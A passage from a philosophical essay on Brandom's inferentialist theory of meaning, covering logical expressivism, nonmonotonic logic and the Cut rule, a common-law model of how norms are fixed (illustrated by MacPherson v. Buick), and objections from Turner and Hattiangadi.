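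This is a good defense of Brandom's theory of meaning, but the theory still takes at least some norms for granted. Rosen's comparison with the Vermeer applies here too, since we normally explain why it is proper to hold a chemist to something by pointing out that he is committed to it.

To reconcile the two points of view, Lauer compares the observer to someone on a diving platform in the middle of a pool. From there she can see the shape of the pool and patterns in how people swim, but she can't swim until she jumps back in. He thinks we can likewise look at our own norms from outside and see only attitudes, or argue about what is correct, but not both at once. But the observer and the historian seem to disagree, whereas the diver and the swimmers have nothing to disagree about. The historian says that a standard goes beyond attitudes, so either she is mistaken or the observer, who sees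 only attitudes, has left something out.

Brandom could give up the claim that norms are nothing more than attitudes but keep the claim that there would be no norms without attitudes. People would then make norms the way the two friends made their bet. Neither friend would owe anything if they hadn't agreed to the bet, but their agreement doesn't determine who owes whom. This thesis is weaker than phenomenalism, but it can explain how a community can be wrong about a norm it created. It doesn't explain how a word like "rain" or "mass" came to have one standard rather than another. Brandom later tries to explain this by looking at how people apply a concept over time.

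## Logic as a way of stating norms already in practice

Chemists could argue about whether acids contain oxygen because they could state the claim "If something is an acid, it contains oxygen." A chemist without the word "if" could still have gone from "This is an acid" to "This contains oxygen", and scowled at a student who didn't. But he couldn't have claimed that the inference was good, so nobody could have denied it. Brandom thinks the job of logical words such as "if" and "not" is to let people state the inferential norms they already follow, a view he calls logical expressivism.

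On the rival view, logical words describe a special realm of logical facts. Shapiro (2018), in *Logical Expressivism and Logical Relations*, says that a central motive for expressivism is to avoid this view, which leaves it mysterious how such facts would relate to the way people talk.

### Inferences without hidden premises

We can infer "Philadelphia is to the east of Pittsburgh" from "Pittsburgh is to the west of Philadelphia", and "The streets will be wet" from "It is raining". Sellars called these material inferences, meaning that they are good because of the content of their non-logical words, such as "west" and "rain".

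Many logicians would say that both inferences are incomplete. If we add the premise "If it is raining, the streets will be wet", the second one takes the form "*p*; if *p* then *q*; so *q*", which is valid whatever *p* and *q* are. A formalist thinks that every good inference is good because of its form, and supplies a hidden premise whenever the form is missing. Brandom says only that we don't have to talk this way. Carroll's Tortoise showed that premises alone never produce a conclusion, so even the formalist must accept some inferences as good without a further premise.

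She might reply that she accepts only a few very general ones, which is tidier than accepting thousands about cities and rain. Brandom answers that we can define formal goodness in terms of material goodness, but not the other way around. We choose some words to hold fixed, and an inference is good because of its form if it is good and stays good however we replace the other words. The inference about Pittsburgh meets this test if we hold "west" and "east" fixed, since any two cities will do, but not if we hold only logical words fixed, because we could replace "east" with "north". The method doesn't determine which words are logical, and we could even hold religious words fixed and find inferences that are good because of their theological form.

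The rain example doesn't quite fit the definition. Someone who lives in a town with covered streets may understand "rain" and "street" well without accepting the inference. Brandom can call the inference material only because he draws no sharp line between what a word means and general facts about the things it applies to, and this exposes him to the worry about holism.

The formalist also argues that "It is raining, so I shall open my umbrella" seems to assume that I want to stay dry, because the inference fails if I want to sing and dance in the rain. Brandom replies that this follows only if a good inference stays good whatever premises we add, a property logicians call monotonicity. Ordinary inferences, such as the one about the struck match, don't have this property, and nobody could list in advance everything that might spoil them. The formalist could add the single premise "Nothing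 interferes", but Brandom points out that this amounts to saying that the match will light except when for some reason it won't.

### Saying that one thing follows from another

Suppose a child treats "It's a dog" as a good reason for "It's an animal", but has no word for "if". In his 2018 lectures, Brandom gives two rules that would be enough to teach her one:

- Say "If *p*, then *q*" when you take the inference from *p* to *q* to be a good one.
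- If you accept "If *p*, then *q*", treat the inference from *p* to *q* as a good one.

She already has every ability these rules require. Brandom compares her to a pupil who can multiply and subtract and needs only to combine these skills in the right order to do long division. The second rule also lets her learn new inferences from other people. A teacher can tell her, "If it's a tomato, it's a fruit," without waiting for her to pick this up from example.

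"Not" does the same for incompatibility. Ann's friends already refuse to let her claim that one liquid is both an acid and pure water. With "not", they can say that if the liquid is pure water, it is not an acid, and Ann can ask them why.

Brandom also states what these words must do in a formal logic. For any set of premises:

- The premises imply "if A then B" exactly when, with A added, they imply B.
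- The premises imply "not A" exactly when adding A makes them incoherent, so that they rule one another out.

He credits the first condition to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey. We can apply both conditions to Ann's bottle. Ben believes that acids turn blue litmus paper red and that the paper is fresh. If we add "The liquid is an acid", his beliefs imply that the paper will turn red, so his beliefs alone imply "If the liquid is an acid, the paper will turn red." If he also sees the paper stay blue, adding "The liquid is an acid" would make his beliefs incoherent, so they imply "The liquid is not an acid." Under the second condition, anything incompatible with A implies "not A". "It is pure water" and "It is soapy water" both imply that the liquid is not an acid, though they differ in what else they imply.

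Logicians have invented many kinds of "if", and Brandom doesn't think we need to choose the right one. With the simplest, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so "If the moon is made of cheese, Paris is in France" is true. We use this "if" to credit an inference with a very modest merit, that it doesn't in fact lead from truth to falsehood. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis wanted an "if" for the stronger claim that the inference *couldn't* lead from truth to falsehood. Everyday English has other uses. In J. L. Austin's example, "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", the speaker doesn't mean that you can infer that there are biscuits from the fact that you want them.

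Accepting a conditional doesn't settle what to believe next. When Ann saw that the litmus paper was still blue, she gave up her claim about the acid rather than conclude that the paper was red. Brandom takes this point from the American philosopher Gilbert Harman, who distinguished between what follows from what, which logic can state, and the activity of changing one's mind.

### Umbrellas, neckties and gossip

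In his 1998 paper, Brandom extends the account to "ought". He gives three examples of practical inferences, which lead from a belief to an intention marked by "shall".

| Inference | For whom it is good | What states the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open my umbrella. | Anyone who prefers to stay dry | A prudential "ought" |
| I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie. | Any bank employee, whatever he prefers | An institutional "ought" |
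| Passing on this gossip would hurt somebody and achieve nothing, so I shall keep it to myself. | Anyone at all | An unconditional "ought" |

The American philosopher Donald Davidson would have treated these practical inferences as incomplete and added premises such as "I want to stay dry" or "Bank employees are obliged to wear neckties." Brandom thinks that such sentences state that a practical inference is good, as "if" does for other inferences, and that the inference was already good before anybody stated it.

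Each kind of "ought" covers a different family of inferences. If we think that Emma has good reason to open her umbrella, we will also think that she has good reason to stand under an awning or stay in the car when only that would keep her dry. To treat all these inferences as good for her is to attribute to her a preference for staying dry. The inference about the necktie doesn't generalize in this way. A bank clerk presumably shouldn't come to work dressed as a clown either, but that is a separate norm of the bank's. Such norms apply to him because he works at the bank, regardless of what he wants or even realizes. The inference about gossip doesn't depend on a person's preferences or job.

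Followers of David Hume try to model all three examples on the umbrella example, so that the clerk has a reason to wear a tie only if he wants to keep his job or do his duty. Followers of Kant try to model them all on the gossip example, so that merely wanting to stay dry is never a reason by itself. Brandom thinks each group is generalizing from one kind of case.

He is less convincing when he says we know only that a *contrary* desire, such as Gene Kelly's, would spoil the umbrella inference. Emma might simply not care whether she gets wet, and then it is hard to see why she should bother with an umbrella. Brandom can agree that the inference is no good for her, because nobody would attribute the preference to her. But that concedes to the Humean that her preference matters. They would still disagree about whether it matters as a premise or as a condition on which inferences are good for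 her.

The distinction between "should" and "shall" also helps Brandom explain weakness of will. A speaker uses "should" to attribute a commitment to act, and "shall" to acknowledge one in the way that normally leads to action. A smoker who says "I should stop" attributes the commitment to himself just as he might attribute it to his brother, but he may not be prepared to say "I shall stop."

### A word with a bad inference built in

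The British philosopher Michael Dummett discussed the word "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans, in *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973). People who used the word applied it to anyone of German nationality, and inferred from it that the person was barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans. Such a speaker could go from "Hans is German" to "Hans is a Boche" and from there to "Hans is cruel" without having to say outright that Germans are cruel, because using the word already involved accepting both inferences.

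Someone who objects can't answer that Hans is not a Boche, because he is German, and that is all the rules for the word require. If she agrees that he is one, she has agreed that he is cruel. Brandom concludes that she must refuse to use the word at all. He compares this to Oscar Wilde's response in court when counsel asked him whether a story was blasphemous. Wilde replied that the word was not one of his.

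With "if", she can also say what is wrong by putting the hidden step into a sentence, "If someone is German, he is cruel," and asking the speaker whether he believes it. He now has a claim to defend. She can ask for his evidence and mention the gentle Germans she knows, and if he has no answer, he loses his entitlement to the claim. Brandom thinks that stating their norms lets people give reasons for and against an inference that they previously either made or didn't make.

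Dummett suspected that "Boche" was objectionable because it let people draw conclusions from their old words that they couldn't have drawn before. Brandom replies that useful new concepts do this too. Before anyone had the concept of an acid, people had little reason to infer "This liquid will eat away chalk" from "This liquid tastes sour." The concept connects the two. So the objection to "Boche" is just that the inference it licenses is bad, and we learn this by finding out about Germans, not by studying the form of the argument.

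However, stating a bad norm doesn't get rid of it. The speaker may admit that Germans are no crueler than anyone else and still cross the street when he sees Hans. His neighbors can at least point out that he isn't acting on what he said. Any replacement norm also depends on practice. "Judge each person by what he has done" is a better rule, but people who follow it have to be able to recognize cruelty, and the regress of rules shows that they can't do this by rules alone.

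### A struck match and a wet one

Modern logic developed around mathematics, where a valid proof stays valid whatever else we learn. According to Horty (2026), in *Ulf Hlobil and Robert Brandom, Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*, philosophers who explain meaning by inference have often worked on formal proofs and arrived at a view of mathematics, whereas Brandom's version centers on empirical language. In empirical language, a new premise can defeat an inference that was good without it. Hlobil and Brandom (2025), in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*, set out to build a logic that can state such inferences.

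They start from sentences without logical words and the facts about which premises imply which conclusions. For example, "I strike the match" implies "The match lights", but "I strike the match" and "The match is wet" together don't. They then add "if" by Ramsey's condition, on which premises imply "If A, then B" just when those premises and A together imply B. So "If I strike the match, it lights" follows when there are no other premises. It doesn't follow from "The match is wet", because that premise and "I strike the match" don't together imply that the match lights. The conditional therefore has the same exceptions as the inference it states, without anyone having to list them.

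This turns out to be hard to combine with the usual rules of logic. In the 2018 lectures, Brandom reports a short proof by Ulf Hlobil, which runs as follows for the match:

1. "I strike the match" implies "The match lights."
2. "I strike the match", "The match lights" and "The match is wet" together imply "The match lights", because it is already one of the premises.
3. By the condition for "if", "I strike the match" and "The match lights" together imply "If the match is wet, it lights."
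4. By step 1, striking the match already implies that it lights, so we can drop "The match lights" from the premises. "I strike the match" alone then implies "If the match is wet, it lights."
5. By the condition for "if" again, "I strike the match" and "The match is wet" together imply "The match lights."

We have proved that a wet match lights, and we could have proved the same about a match in a room without oxygen. If every step is allowed, no added premise can defeat a good inference.

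Hlobil and Brandom reject step 4 because it relies on Cut, a principle that lets us drop a premise if the others already imply it. In step 3, we are given that the match lights, so learning that the match is wet can't change that. In step 4, we only expect it to light, because I struck it, and we should give up that expectation if we learn that it is wet. Brandom thinks scientists have the same reason to distinguish what their theory predicts from what they have measured, even when the two agree.

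Giving up Cut means that we can't always use our conclusions as premises. We do this all the time, but it is risky when the inferences are uncertain. Suppose we count an inference as good when its premises make the conclusion at least 90 percent likely. A red sky makes fine weather 90 percent likely, and a red sky together with fine weather makes it 90 percent likely that the ferry will run. If the ferry never runs in bad weather, then a red sky alone makes it only 81 percent likely to run, which is below the threshold even though each step met it. Cut can still hold for particular subjects, such as arithmetic. Other logicians keep Cut for defeasible reasoning in general, and they have to give up Ramsey's condition in this simple form.

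Adding information can also make incoherent claims coherent. We might treat the claims that a match was wet, that I struck it, and that it lit as incompatible until we learn that somebody had coated the match in wax. In classical logic, incoherent premises imply everything, so before we learned about the wax we could have inferred that the moon is made of cheese. In the logics Brandom describes, premises are guaranteed to imply everything only if they would stay incoherent whatever we added.

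The resulting system is called NMMS, for "nonmonotonic, multisuccedent" ("multisuccedent" means that it allows several conclusions at once). *Abstracts of VoR lectures*, a summary of lectures Brandom gave in 2025, describes it as able to express all the relations of implication and incompatibility in almost any vocabulary. *Handout for Lecture 3 Roles and Reasons* states more exactly that, for any set of implications among the basic sentences, the logical language contains a single implication that is good in exactly the cases where all of those are good.

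### Reporting a norm and changing it

If logical words only state norms that were already there, adding them to a language shouldn't change which of its existing inferences are good. Hlobil (2016), in *A Nonmonotonic Sequent Calculus*, makes this a requirement, called conservativeness. An implication that doesn't contain the new word must hold after we add the word if and only if it held before.

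The requirement excludes words like "tonk", which the philosopher Arthur Prior invented in 1960. The rules for "tonk" let us infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". Anyone who adopted the word could go from "It is raining" to "It is raining tonk the moon is made of cheese", and then to "The moon is made of cheese." An ordinary word such as "acid" may introduce new inferences, but a logical word that did so would change the norms it was supposed to state.

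Conservativeness shows that people *can* state norms without changing them, but not that they usually do, because the formal work starts from a language in which what implies what is already settled. In the office with the stamps, what implied what was still in doubt. If the supervisor puts up a notice asking people to wash their cups, she is reporting a norm, since everyone already objects to dirty ones. But the notice also changes what people can do, because a newcomer can now quote it back to her when she leaves her own cup in the sink, and someone can ask whether a rota would be fairer.

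A false statement of a norm can also help to bring that norm about. Schoolteachers long taught that an English sentence must not end with a preposition, although good writers had ended sentences that way for centuries. The rule was false as a description of English, but enough pupils believed it that many people came to wince at such sentences and rewrite their own.

It is harder to say what the supervisor is doing if she announces, "If a form is complete, stamp it, however long it is." She may be reporting what the clerk should have done with form 51 all along or deciding it now, depending on whether his stamping of the previous 50 forms had already determined what he should do with the next one.

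## How past applications fix a norm: the common-law model

On Brandom's later view, the supervisor both reports a norm and decides it. In *A Hegelian Model of Legal Concept Determination* (2014), he argues that people make a concept's norm as they apply the concept. His model is the common law, which English and American courts have built up through their decisions in particular cases. He develops the idea in *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), a book on Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*.

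### A judge with only earlier decisions

Suppose a judge hears a case that no statute covers. She has to go by earlier decisions, but nobody has told her which ones matter. She chooses some of them as precedents, picks out the facts in them that she thinks were important, and states a principle that explains why they were. She then applies this principle to the new case.

Brandom, quoted in Canale's *Inferential Authority in Practical Reasoning* (2025), says that the judge has made the legal concepts a little more definite and has given later judges a precedent to which they are "at least potentially responsible". They are only potentially responsible because a later judge may decide that the precedent doesn't bind her, on the grounds that her own case differs in some important way or that the earlier court made a mistake.

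Earlier and later judges therefore have authority over each other. A judge in 1900 has authority over a judge in 1950, who must justify her ruling by the decisions she inherits. She also has authority over him, since she decides what his ruling stands for and whether it was right. As with the jeweler and her customer, neither judge has the final say, though here the earlier judge can't reply to the later one.

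Brandom offers this model as a reply to American legal realists such as Jerome Frank, who doubted that legal concepts have any very definite content. Canale mentions the label "digestive jurisprudence", which suggests that a judge's breakfast may influence a ruling as much as precedent does. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had already compared judges to authors who take turns writing the chapters of one novel, each continuing the story so far. Brandom thinks this comparison gives only the form of an account, and he tries to supply the rest by explaining what authority each author has over the others.

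### From mislabeled poison to a car wheel

A line of New York cases about defective products illustrates the model, though the example isn't Brandom's. The cases began from a rule that a careless maker or supplier was liable only to the person he had dealt with. In 1842 an English court refused to compensate the driver of a mail coach that had broken down, because the contractor responsible for repairing it had made his agreement with the postmaster-general, not the driver. Lord Abinger, one of the judges, warned that otherwise anyone passing when a coach overturned could sue.

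Ten years later, in *Thomas v. Winchester*, New York's highest court made an exception. A dealer had labeled some belladonna, a deadly poison, as extract of dandelion and sold it to a druggist, who unknowingly gave it to a patient. The court held the dealer liable to the patient because his carelessness had put human life in imminent danger. Chief Judge Ruggles contrasted this with a badly built wagon. If it overturned and hurt a man who had hired it from a later owner, he wrote, the builder would owe that man nothing.

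Later courts had to decide which other products were like the poison. In 1916 Donald MacPherson's case reached the same court. He had bought a Buick from a dealer, and a wheel with spokes of defective wood had collapsed and thrown him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and hadn't tested it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote the majority opinion, which law schools still teach, according to Columbia Magazine. Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, went through the earlier cases as follows:

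| Case | What failed | Was the supplier liable to someone other than the buyer? | Cardozo's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852) | A label on a poison | Yes | A mislabeled poison is likely to injure anyone who gets it. |
| *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870) | A balance wheel on a circular saw | No | The buyer knew of the defect and accepted the risk. The wheel lasted five years, so the danger can hardly have been imminent. |
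| *Losee v. Clute* (1873) | A steam boiler | No | The buyer tested the boiler himself, and the maker knew that his own test was not the final one. |
| *Devlin v. Smith* (1882) | A painters' scaffold | Yes | The builder knew that workmen would use it, and that it would be a trap if he built it badly. |
| *Torgeson v. Schultz* (1908) | A bottle of aerated water | Yes | As with the urn, its normal function is harmless, but it is dangerous if badly made. |
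| *Statler v. Ray* (1909) | A restaurant's coffee urn | Yes | It could endanger many people if badly made. |

Buick argued that the exception covered only things whose normal function is to injure or destroy, such as poisons, explosives and weapons. Cardozo answered that nobody thinks of a coffee urn that way. He concluded that the exception applies to anything reasonably certain to endanger life if made carelessly. If the maker also knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again, he owes those people a duty of care. Buick's car could go 50 miles an hour and had seats for three. Buick claimed to owe a duty only to the dealer who bought the car from it, though he was about the only person almost certain not to drive it.

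### The norm as made and as found

Brandom calls what Cardozo did rational reconstruction, which means retelling past applications of a concept as the gradual discovery of one norm that governed them all along. Cardozo wrote that New York's courts had never doubted the principle of *Thomas v. Winchester*, though they might sometimes have applied it wrongly. In his account, the early cases interpreted the principle narrowly, and later judges came to see how broadly it applied.

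The retelling leaves some things out. Cardozo wrote that the boiler case "must be confined to its special facts", and that courts might now reject some of the illustrations in the 1852 opinion. Ruggles had been sure that the wagon's builder was not liable. If Cardozo was right, Ruggles's own principle committed him to more than he realized, as Ann may be committed to more than she realizes when she calls a liquid an acid.

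Cardozo also admitted that, whatever the rule of 1852 had once been, "it has no longer that restricted meaning". He thought the principle had stayed the same but now applied to more things.

Brandom thinks both descriptions are correct. As Canale explains, a judge who looks back is trying to find out which norm the earlier decisions reveal. In the same ruling, she also looks forward and makes some applications correct by treating them as correct. Brandom uses Hegel's word *forgiveness* for the willingness to retell other people's decisions by finding a norm in them that those people may have only half understood. The judge in turn has to trust that later judges will do the same for her.

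It is still odd to say that one ruling both created a norm and found it. Buick sold the car years before Cardozo wrote his 1916 opinion. If Cardozo created the duty, Buick had to pay for breaking a duty it didn't have when it sold the car. If the duty already existed, it is hard to see what Cardozo created.

Brandom can reply that later events often change what we can truly say about earlier ones. The Prague revolt of 1618 was the beginning of the Thirty Years' War, but nobody could have known this at the time, and it would not have been true if the fighting had stopped that winter. Perhaps Buick's duty in selling the car also depended partly on what courts did afterward. This removes the contradiction, but a duty is supposed to guide people when they act, and nobody at Buick could be guided by an opinion Cardozo had not yet written. At most, they could have read the earlier cases and tried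 to guess how a judge would retell them.

### Whether a judge can invent a tradition

They might well have guessed wrong, because Chief Judge Willard Bartlett read the same cases and dissented. He took the law to be the old rule that a maker is liable only to his buyer, with an exception for products that are dangerous in themselves. He argued that the 90-foot scaffold fell under the exception because the court in 1882 had thought it inherently dangerous. Bartlett pointed out that at eight miles an hour, the speed MacPherson had been driving, a weak wheel is no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage, and Ruggles had assumed that the maker of a carriage would not be liable. Bartlett thought that if the rule was out of date, the legislature should change it. A federal appeals court had ruled for Cadillac on very similar facts the year before.

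Gerrymandering therefore seems to return, with judicial decisions in place of stamped forms. We can make up a third rule, that a maker is liable to strangers only for things that contain something to swallow or support a painter. This rule fits all six cases in the table, since it covers the poison, the scaffold, the bottle and the urn, and excludes the saw and the boiler. Under this rule, MacPherson would have lost.

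No judge would accept the rule about painters. Brandom's model can explain why, since a judge must justify her decision as well as make it fit the earlier ones. The fact that a product contains something meant to be swallowed doesn't help explain why its maker should owe care to strangers. But we reject the rule by relying on a shared sense of what counts as a good reason in law. That sense is itself a norm, and the judge needs it before she can begin to retell the earlier cases.

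It also doesn't help us choose between Cardozo and Bartlett. Each had a respectable reason for his reading. Cardozo thought that people who can foresee an injury should try to prevent it, and Bartlett thought that courts should leave settled rules alone.

### Answering to later judges

Brandom replies that a judge who invents a tradition is accountable to the judges who come after her. If Cardozo's principle had been only an excuse for making Buick pay, later judges could have ignored it or confined his decision to its facts.

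In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the case of May Donoghue, who said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposed snail in it. A friend had bought the bottle, so she had no contract with anyone. Lord Macmillan, who sided with her, called *Thomas v. Winchester* "a sound decision" and wrote that American courts had considerably developed its principle. He then discussed the case of MacPherson's car. He recognized the line that Cardozo had drawn, although no New York decision could bind him.

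Having to answer to future judges does constrain a judge. If she wants her ruling to last, she has to give reasons that other people can use, and a principle designed to produce one result will soon cause them problems in other cases. But this constraint could not have settled MacPherson's case in March 1916, because Cardozo and Bartlett would both have to answer to the same future judges. Telling an undecided colleague that her vote would be reviewed would not have helped her choose between them. She could have tried to predict what later judges would think, but they would be asking whether she had been right, and presumably wouldn't count a correct prediction of their answer as a reason for her vote.

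A further difficulty is that if later judges' approval *makes* a ruling right, any mistake becomes correct once enough of them have followed it. That would be an I-we account in which the community is spread out over time. If later judges can be wrong too, we have to look to still later ones, and there is no last judge. Like the regress of sanctions, this series doesn't explain what makes any ruling right.

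Brandom thinks we shouldn't expect a norm to have a sharp answer for every case at every moment. Concepts are definite, in his view, in the sense that people keep making them more so. This seems sensible for the clerk, who is holding form 51 before anyone has retold the history of the first 50. Perhaps there is no answer yet, and the supervisor will give one that fits what he has done. The view is harder to accept for mass, because whether the universe contains enough of it to collapse doesn't seem to depend on how physicists decide to continue using the word.

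### Who gets to tell the story

If later judges decide what earlier decisions meant, those who prevail can interpret the decisions to suit themselves. Five of the six judges who voted in 1916 sided with MacPherson, so Cardozo's reading of the earlier cases became law and Bartlett's became a dissent. Bartlett's dissent was published, so a later court could have revived his reading, but most people who lose an argument about a norm leave no such record.

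Suppose the mine closes in the town where people disagreed about the ring, and the miners, who called only pure metal "gold", all move away. Fifty years later, a local historian writes that "gold" had always covered pale alloys too, and that the miners never quite mastered the word. The historian presents the past as one norm gradually becoming clear, and the miners are no longer there to object.

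Brandom can reply that the historian answers to later historians, one of whom may find the miners' letters. That is true if the letters survive and someone looks for them. He could also say that she should have been more forgiving and tried to find the sense in what the miners did. She might then have noticed that people who sell metal by its purity have good reason to be strict about the word. But she still decides what in the miners' practice needs forgiving.

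*Hegel and the Ethics of Brandom's Metaphysics* (2018) makes a related criticism. For Hegel, people determine norms by recognizing one another's authority, and the article argues that Brandom overlooks Hegel's idea that these relationships are *ethical*. If this is right, the historian owes the miners a fair hearing even if no one ever checks her work. Brandom would need to add this obligation to the model, because a story can present the past as steady progress while treating the people in it unfairly.

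### What courts have that speakers lack

Canale objects that Brandom leaves out the institutions that make precedent work. Legal rules determine who must give reasons in a trial, which kinds of reason the court will admit, and who makes the final decision. The judges who apply these rules usually didn't make them. Canale also quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who says that a court's decision "is binding even if it is mistaken", though another court can overturn it. Buick had to pay whether or not Bartlett had the better argument. Canale concludes that judges can give legal concepts definite content because they work within such institutions, so their example doesn't explain how concepts become definite anywhere else.

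Brandom could answer that people also have to interpret the rules that set up courts. He makes this point about statutes in *A Spirit of Trust*, arguing that judges determine what a statute means in much the way they determine the common law. This is a fair point about law, but it doesn't show that ordinary speakers have anything like a court.

Raz's phrase also shows a limit to Canale's objection. If a binding decision can be mistaken, a court can settle a dispute without being right, and Brandom wants to explain what being right is. But the power to bind affects what the law becomes. After 1916, a New York trial judge who agreed with Bartlett still had to follow Cardozo, whereas nobody has to call a ring gold because a neighbor called a similar one gold yesterday. In ordinary talk, past speakers have much less authority over later ones than the model suggests.

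Scientists have no such courts either, but they can test their claims against the things they describe. A review of *A Spirit of Trust* quotes Brandom's view that what we represent has authority over how we represent it, by "serving as a standard for assessments of its correctness". So when chemists retell the history of the word "acid", they can appeal to the acids themselves as well as to what earlier chemists called acids. Davy showed that Lavoisier was wrong to think that all acids contain oxygen, and in 1838 Justus von Liebig proposed that acids contain hydrogen that a metal can replace. We can easily tell this history as the gradual discovery of what acids had in common all along.

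In 1923, however, chemists proposed two new definitions of an acid. The Danish chemist Johannes Brønsted defined it as a substance that can give up a hydrogen ion, and the American chemist Gilbert Lewis defined it as one that can accept a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride contains no hydrogen, so it is an acid only on Lewis's definition. Chemists agree about how the compound behaves and still use both definitions, so a historian could present either one as what earlier chemists had meant by "acid".

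## The case that implicit norms do not exist or explain nothing

If a historian could take either definition of an acid as what earlier chemists had meant, perhaps those chemists had no unstated standard. They may only have had habits of using the word, which usually agreed, and formed new ones when the old ones stopped agreeing. The American social theorist Stephen Turner thinks that what we call implicit norms are, in general, only habits like these.

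### Two clerks with different habits

In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), Turner observes that scholars in many fields explain what people do by appealing to something unspoken that those people share, such as a tradition, a paradigm or tacit knowledge. He had meant to contribute to such theories, but came to doubt that people share any such thing.

Suppose two clerks learned to stamp forms from the same supervisor. One runs her eye down the page to check that every line has something on it. The other has noticed that applicants sign last, so he looks only for a signature. They have each stamped 50 forms, and the supervisor has nodded every time. Applied to this office, Turner's argument goes roughly like this:

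1. A shared practice is supposed to be something tacit that is the same in everyone who takes part.
2. A new clerk can't see what is in the other clerks' heads. He sees only what they do and how they react to what he does.
3. Different habits can produce the same performances, as they have with these two clerks.
4. So nothing ensures that a newcomer acquires the same tacit thing as his teachers.
5. We don't need to suppose that he does, because separate habits with similar results explain the office just as well.

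Turner concludes that there is no plausible mechanism by which people could transmit a practice. His alternative, quoted in *The Habitual Conception of Action and Social Theory*, is simply "the notion of habit". If two clerks disagree about a signed form with a blank line and their supervisor corrects one of them, the corrected clerk will adjust his habit until she stops complaining, but it may still differ from his colleague's.

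This does not refute Brandom, because his scorekeepers don't need to have what Turner calls, in *Practice Then and Now*, "the same tacit possessions" in their heads. Two people can add up a restaurant bill by different methods, and if they get different totals, at least one of them is wrong. Likewise, the two clerks can be subject to the same standard even though they try to meet it in different ways.

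Turner can still ask where this standard is, if it isn't in anybody's head. But he has to explain why the clerks' colleagues object to an unstamped form but not to a day without humming, since stamping and humming are both habits. *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice* (1998), a review of his book, argues that he relies on habits alone to do the explaining. In later work, Turner adds feelings and beliefs.

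### Shame, gifts and income tax

In *The Tacit and the Explicit*, a reply to critics, Turner borrows the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster's definition of a norm as a propensity to feel shame, and to expect sanctions from others, at the thought of acting in a forbidden way. The norm is social to the extent that other people share the propensity. A clerk who feels ashamed of leaving a form unstamped, but not of failing to hum, has a norm about stamping and none about humming. Turner thinks a tacit norm is nothing more than this. At the tacit level, he writes, correctness is only "what works and what is accepted as correct".

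People usually believe that norms are really binding. Turner explains this belief in *The Argument of Explaining the Normative*, which summarizes his 2010 book *Explaining the Normative*. One of his examples comes from the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who wrote that the Maori believed a force called *hau* attaches to a gift and obliges whoever receives it to give something in return. Nobody now thinks that *hau* exists, but the belief in it was enough to keep people exchanging gifts. Turner calls such beliefs Good Bad Theories, because they help people coordinate but are bad explanations. He thinks "bindingness" is another. We can explain what judges and police officers do by their belief that the law is binding, whether or not it is.

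Zamora-Bonilla, in *Normativity without Normativism*, replies with an example about his income tax. Suppose he owes €25,000 but makes a slip and thinks he owes €25,009. The computer that checks his return ignores differences of less than €10, so nobody believes that he owes €25,000, yet he does. His obligation therefore can't consist in anyone's belief in it. Zamora-Bonilla expects science to explain obligations, which he doesn't regard as supernatural, but he thinks they can be explained without denying that they exist, as physicists have done with rainbows.

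Turner can reply that he objects only to *tacit* norms. Tax law is explicit, and he says that people can have beliefs about explicit rules "in an unambiguous way". But the regress of rules makes it hard to separate explicit norms from tacit ones. A tax law requires €25,000 only if there is a right way to apply it, including a right way to do the arithmetic, and the law can't state all of that. If being right at this unstated level means only working and being accepted, €25,009 is as good an answer as €25,000, because everyone involved accepts it and it causes no trouble.

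Turner might say instead that €25,009 is wrong because the taxpayer would give it up if he checked. He treats false beliefs in general this way, as ones people would exchange for a different belief if they had more information. But more information can also lead people astray. A juror who rightly believes a witness may learn that the witness once lied in court and stop believing him, though he is telling the truth this time. Even with all the information there is, the man who thinks seven times eight is 54 would go on writing 54. We could specify that people must reason *well* from what they learn, but that relies on a standard of good reasoning that Turner hasn't explained.

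Turner's point about explanation is more convincing. The taxpayer hears nothing from the tax office because of how someone programmed its computer, and what he really owes makes no difference. At the restaurant the money fell short because four people together put down less than $84, and we can say so without mentioning what anyone ought to have paid. Brandom can accept this. Someone who believed in *hau* was mistaken about what would happen to him if he kept a gift, but a customer who says the jeweler owes him a refund isn't making a prediction. Turner's comparison works against the customer's claim only if we should believe in nothing except what helps to explain events, a large assumption that his examples don't support.

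Turner's appeal to beliefs also faces a difficulty. A Maori child learned about *hau* from what adults said and did, which would have fitted many different beliefs. If Turner's explanation needs only that her belief ended up roughly like theirs, then a shared practice should need only that people's habits are roughly alike.

### Hattiangadi's argument in steps

Hattiangadi grants that words have correct and incorrect uses. Her complaint is that Brandom hasn't found room for implicit norms between rules and regularities, by his own standards. The case of Emma, who punishes John after he calls something red, belongs to a longer argument in Hattiangadi (2003), *Making it Implicit*:

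1. Brandom explains a person's commitments by other people's attributing them, explains attributing by practical attitudes, and explains these attitudes by dispositions to sanction.
2. The hominids he starts from cannot think or speak. If they could, he would be assuming the contentful thoughts that he wants to explain.
3. So when Emma attributes a commitment to John, all that happens is that she becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others.
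4. Her dispositions fit many different commitments. Brandom himself says that there is no such thing as *the* regularity that a set of responses reinforces.
5. So nothing about Emma makes it the case that she has attributed one of these commitments and not another.
6. Suppose we add that her attributions answer to a standard. By step 4, what she regularly does can't determine how that standard applies. She would have to grasp the standard as a rule, and since she might grasp it wrongly, she would need another rule for that.

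Steps 3 to 5 bring back the objection to regularism, and step 6 brings back the regress.

Nor can *we* settle what Emma is doing by interpreting her, as an anthropologist uses their own standards to understand a distant people. Brandom invented the hominids to show what creatures must do before anyone can state a norm, so the explanation would be in the wrong order if they needed us to state their norms.

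Hattiangadi thinks most of *Making It Explicit* can be read as simply assuming that there are norms and going on to explain meaning, but she points out that Brandom also promises to satisfy the conditions he takes from Wittgenstein. McDowell can decline to explain norms because he rejects the reasoning that seems to make an explanation necessary, but Brandom accepts that reasoning, so he can't decline on the same grounds.

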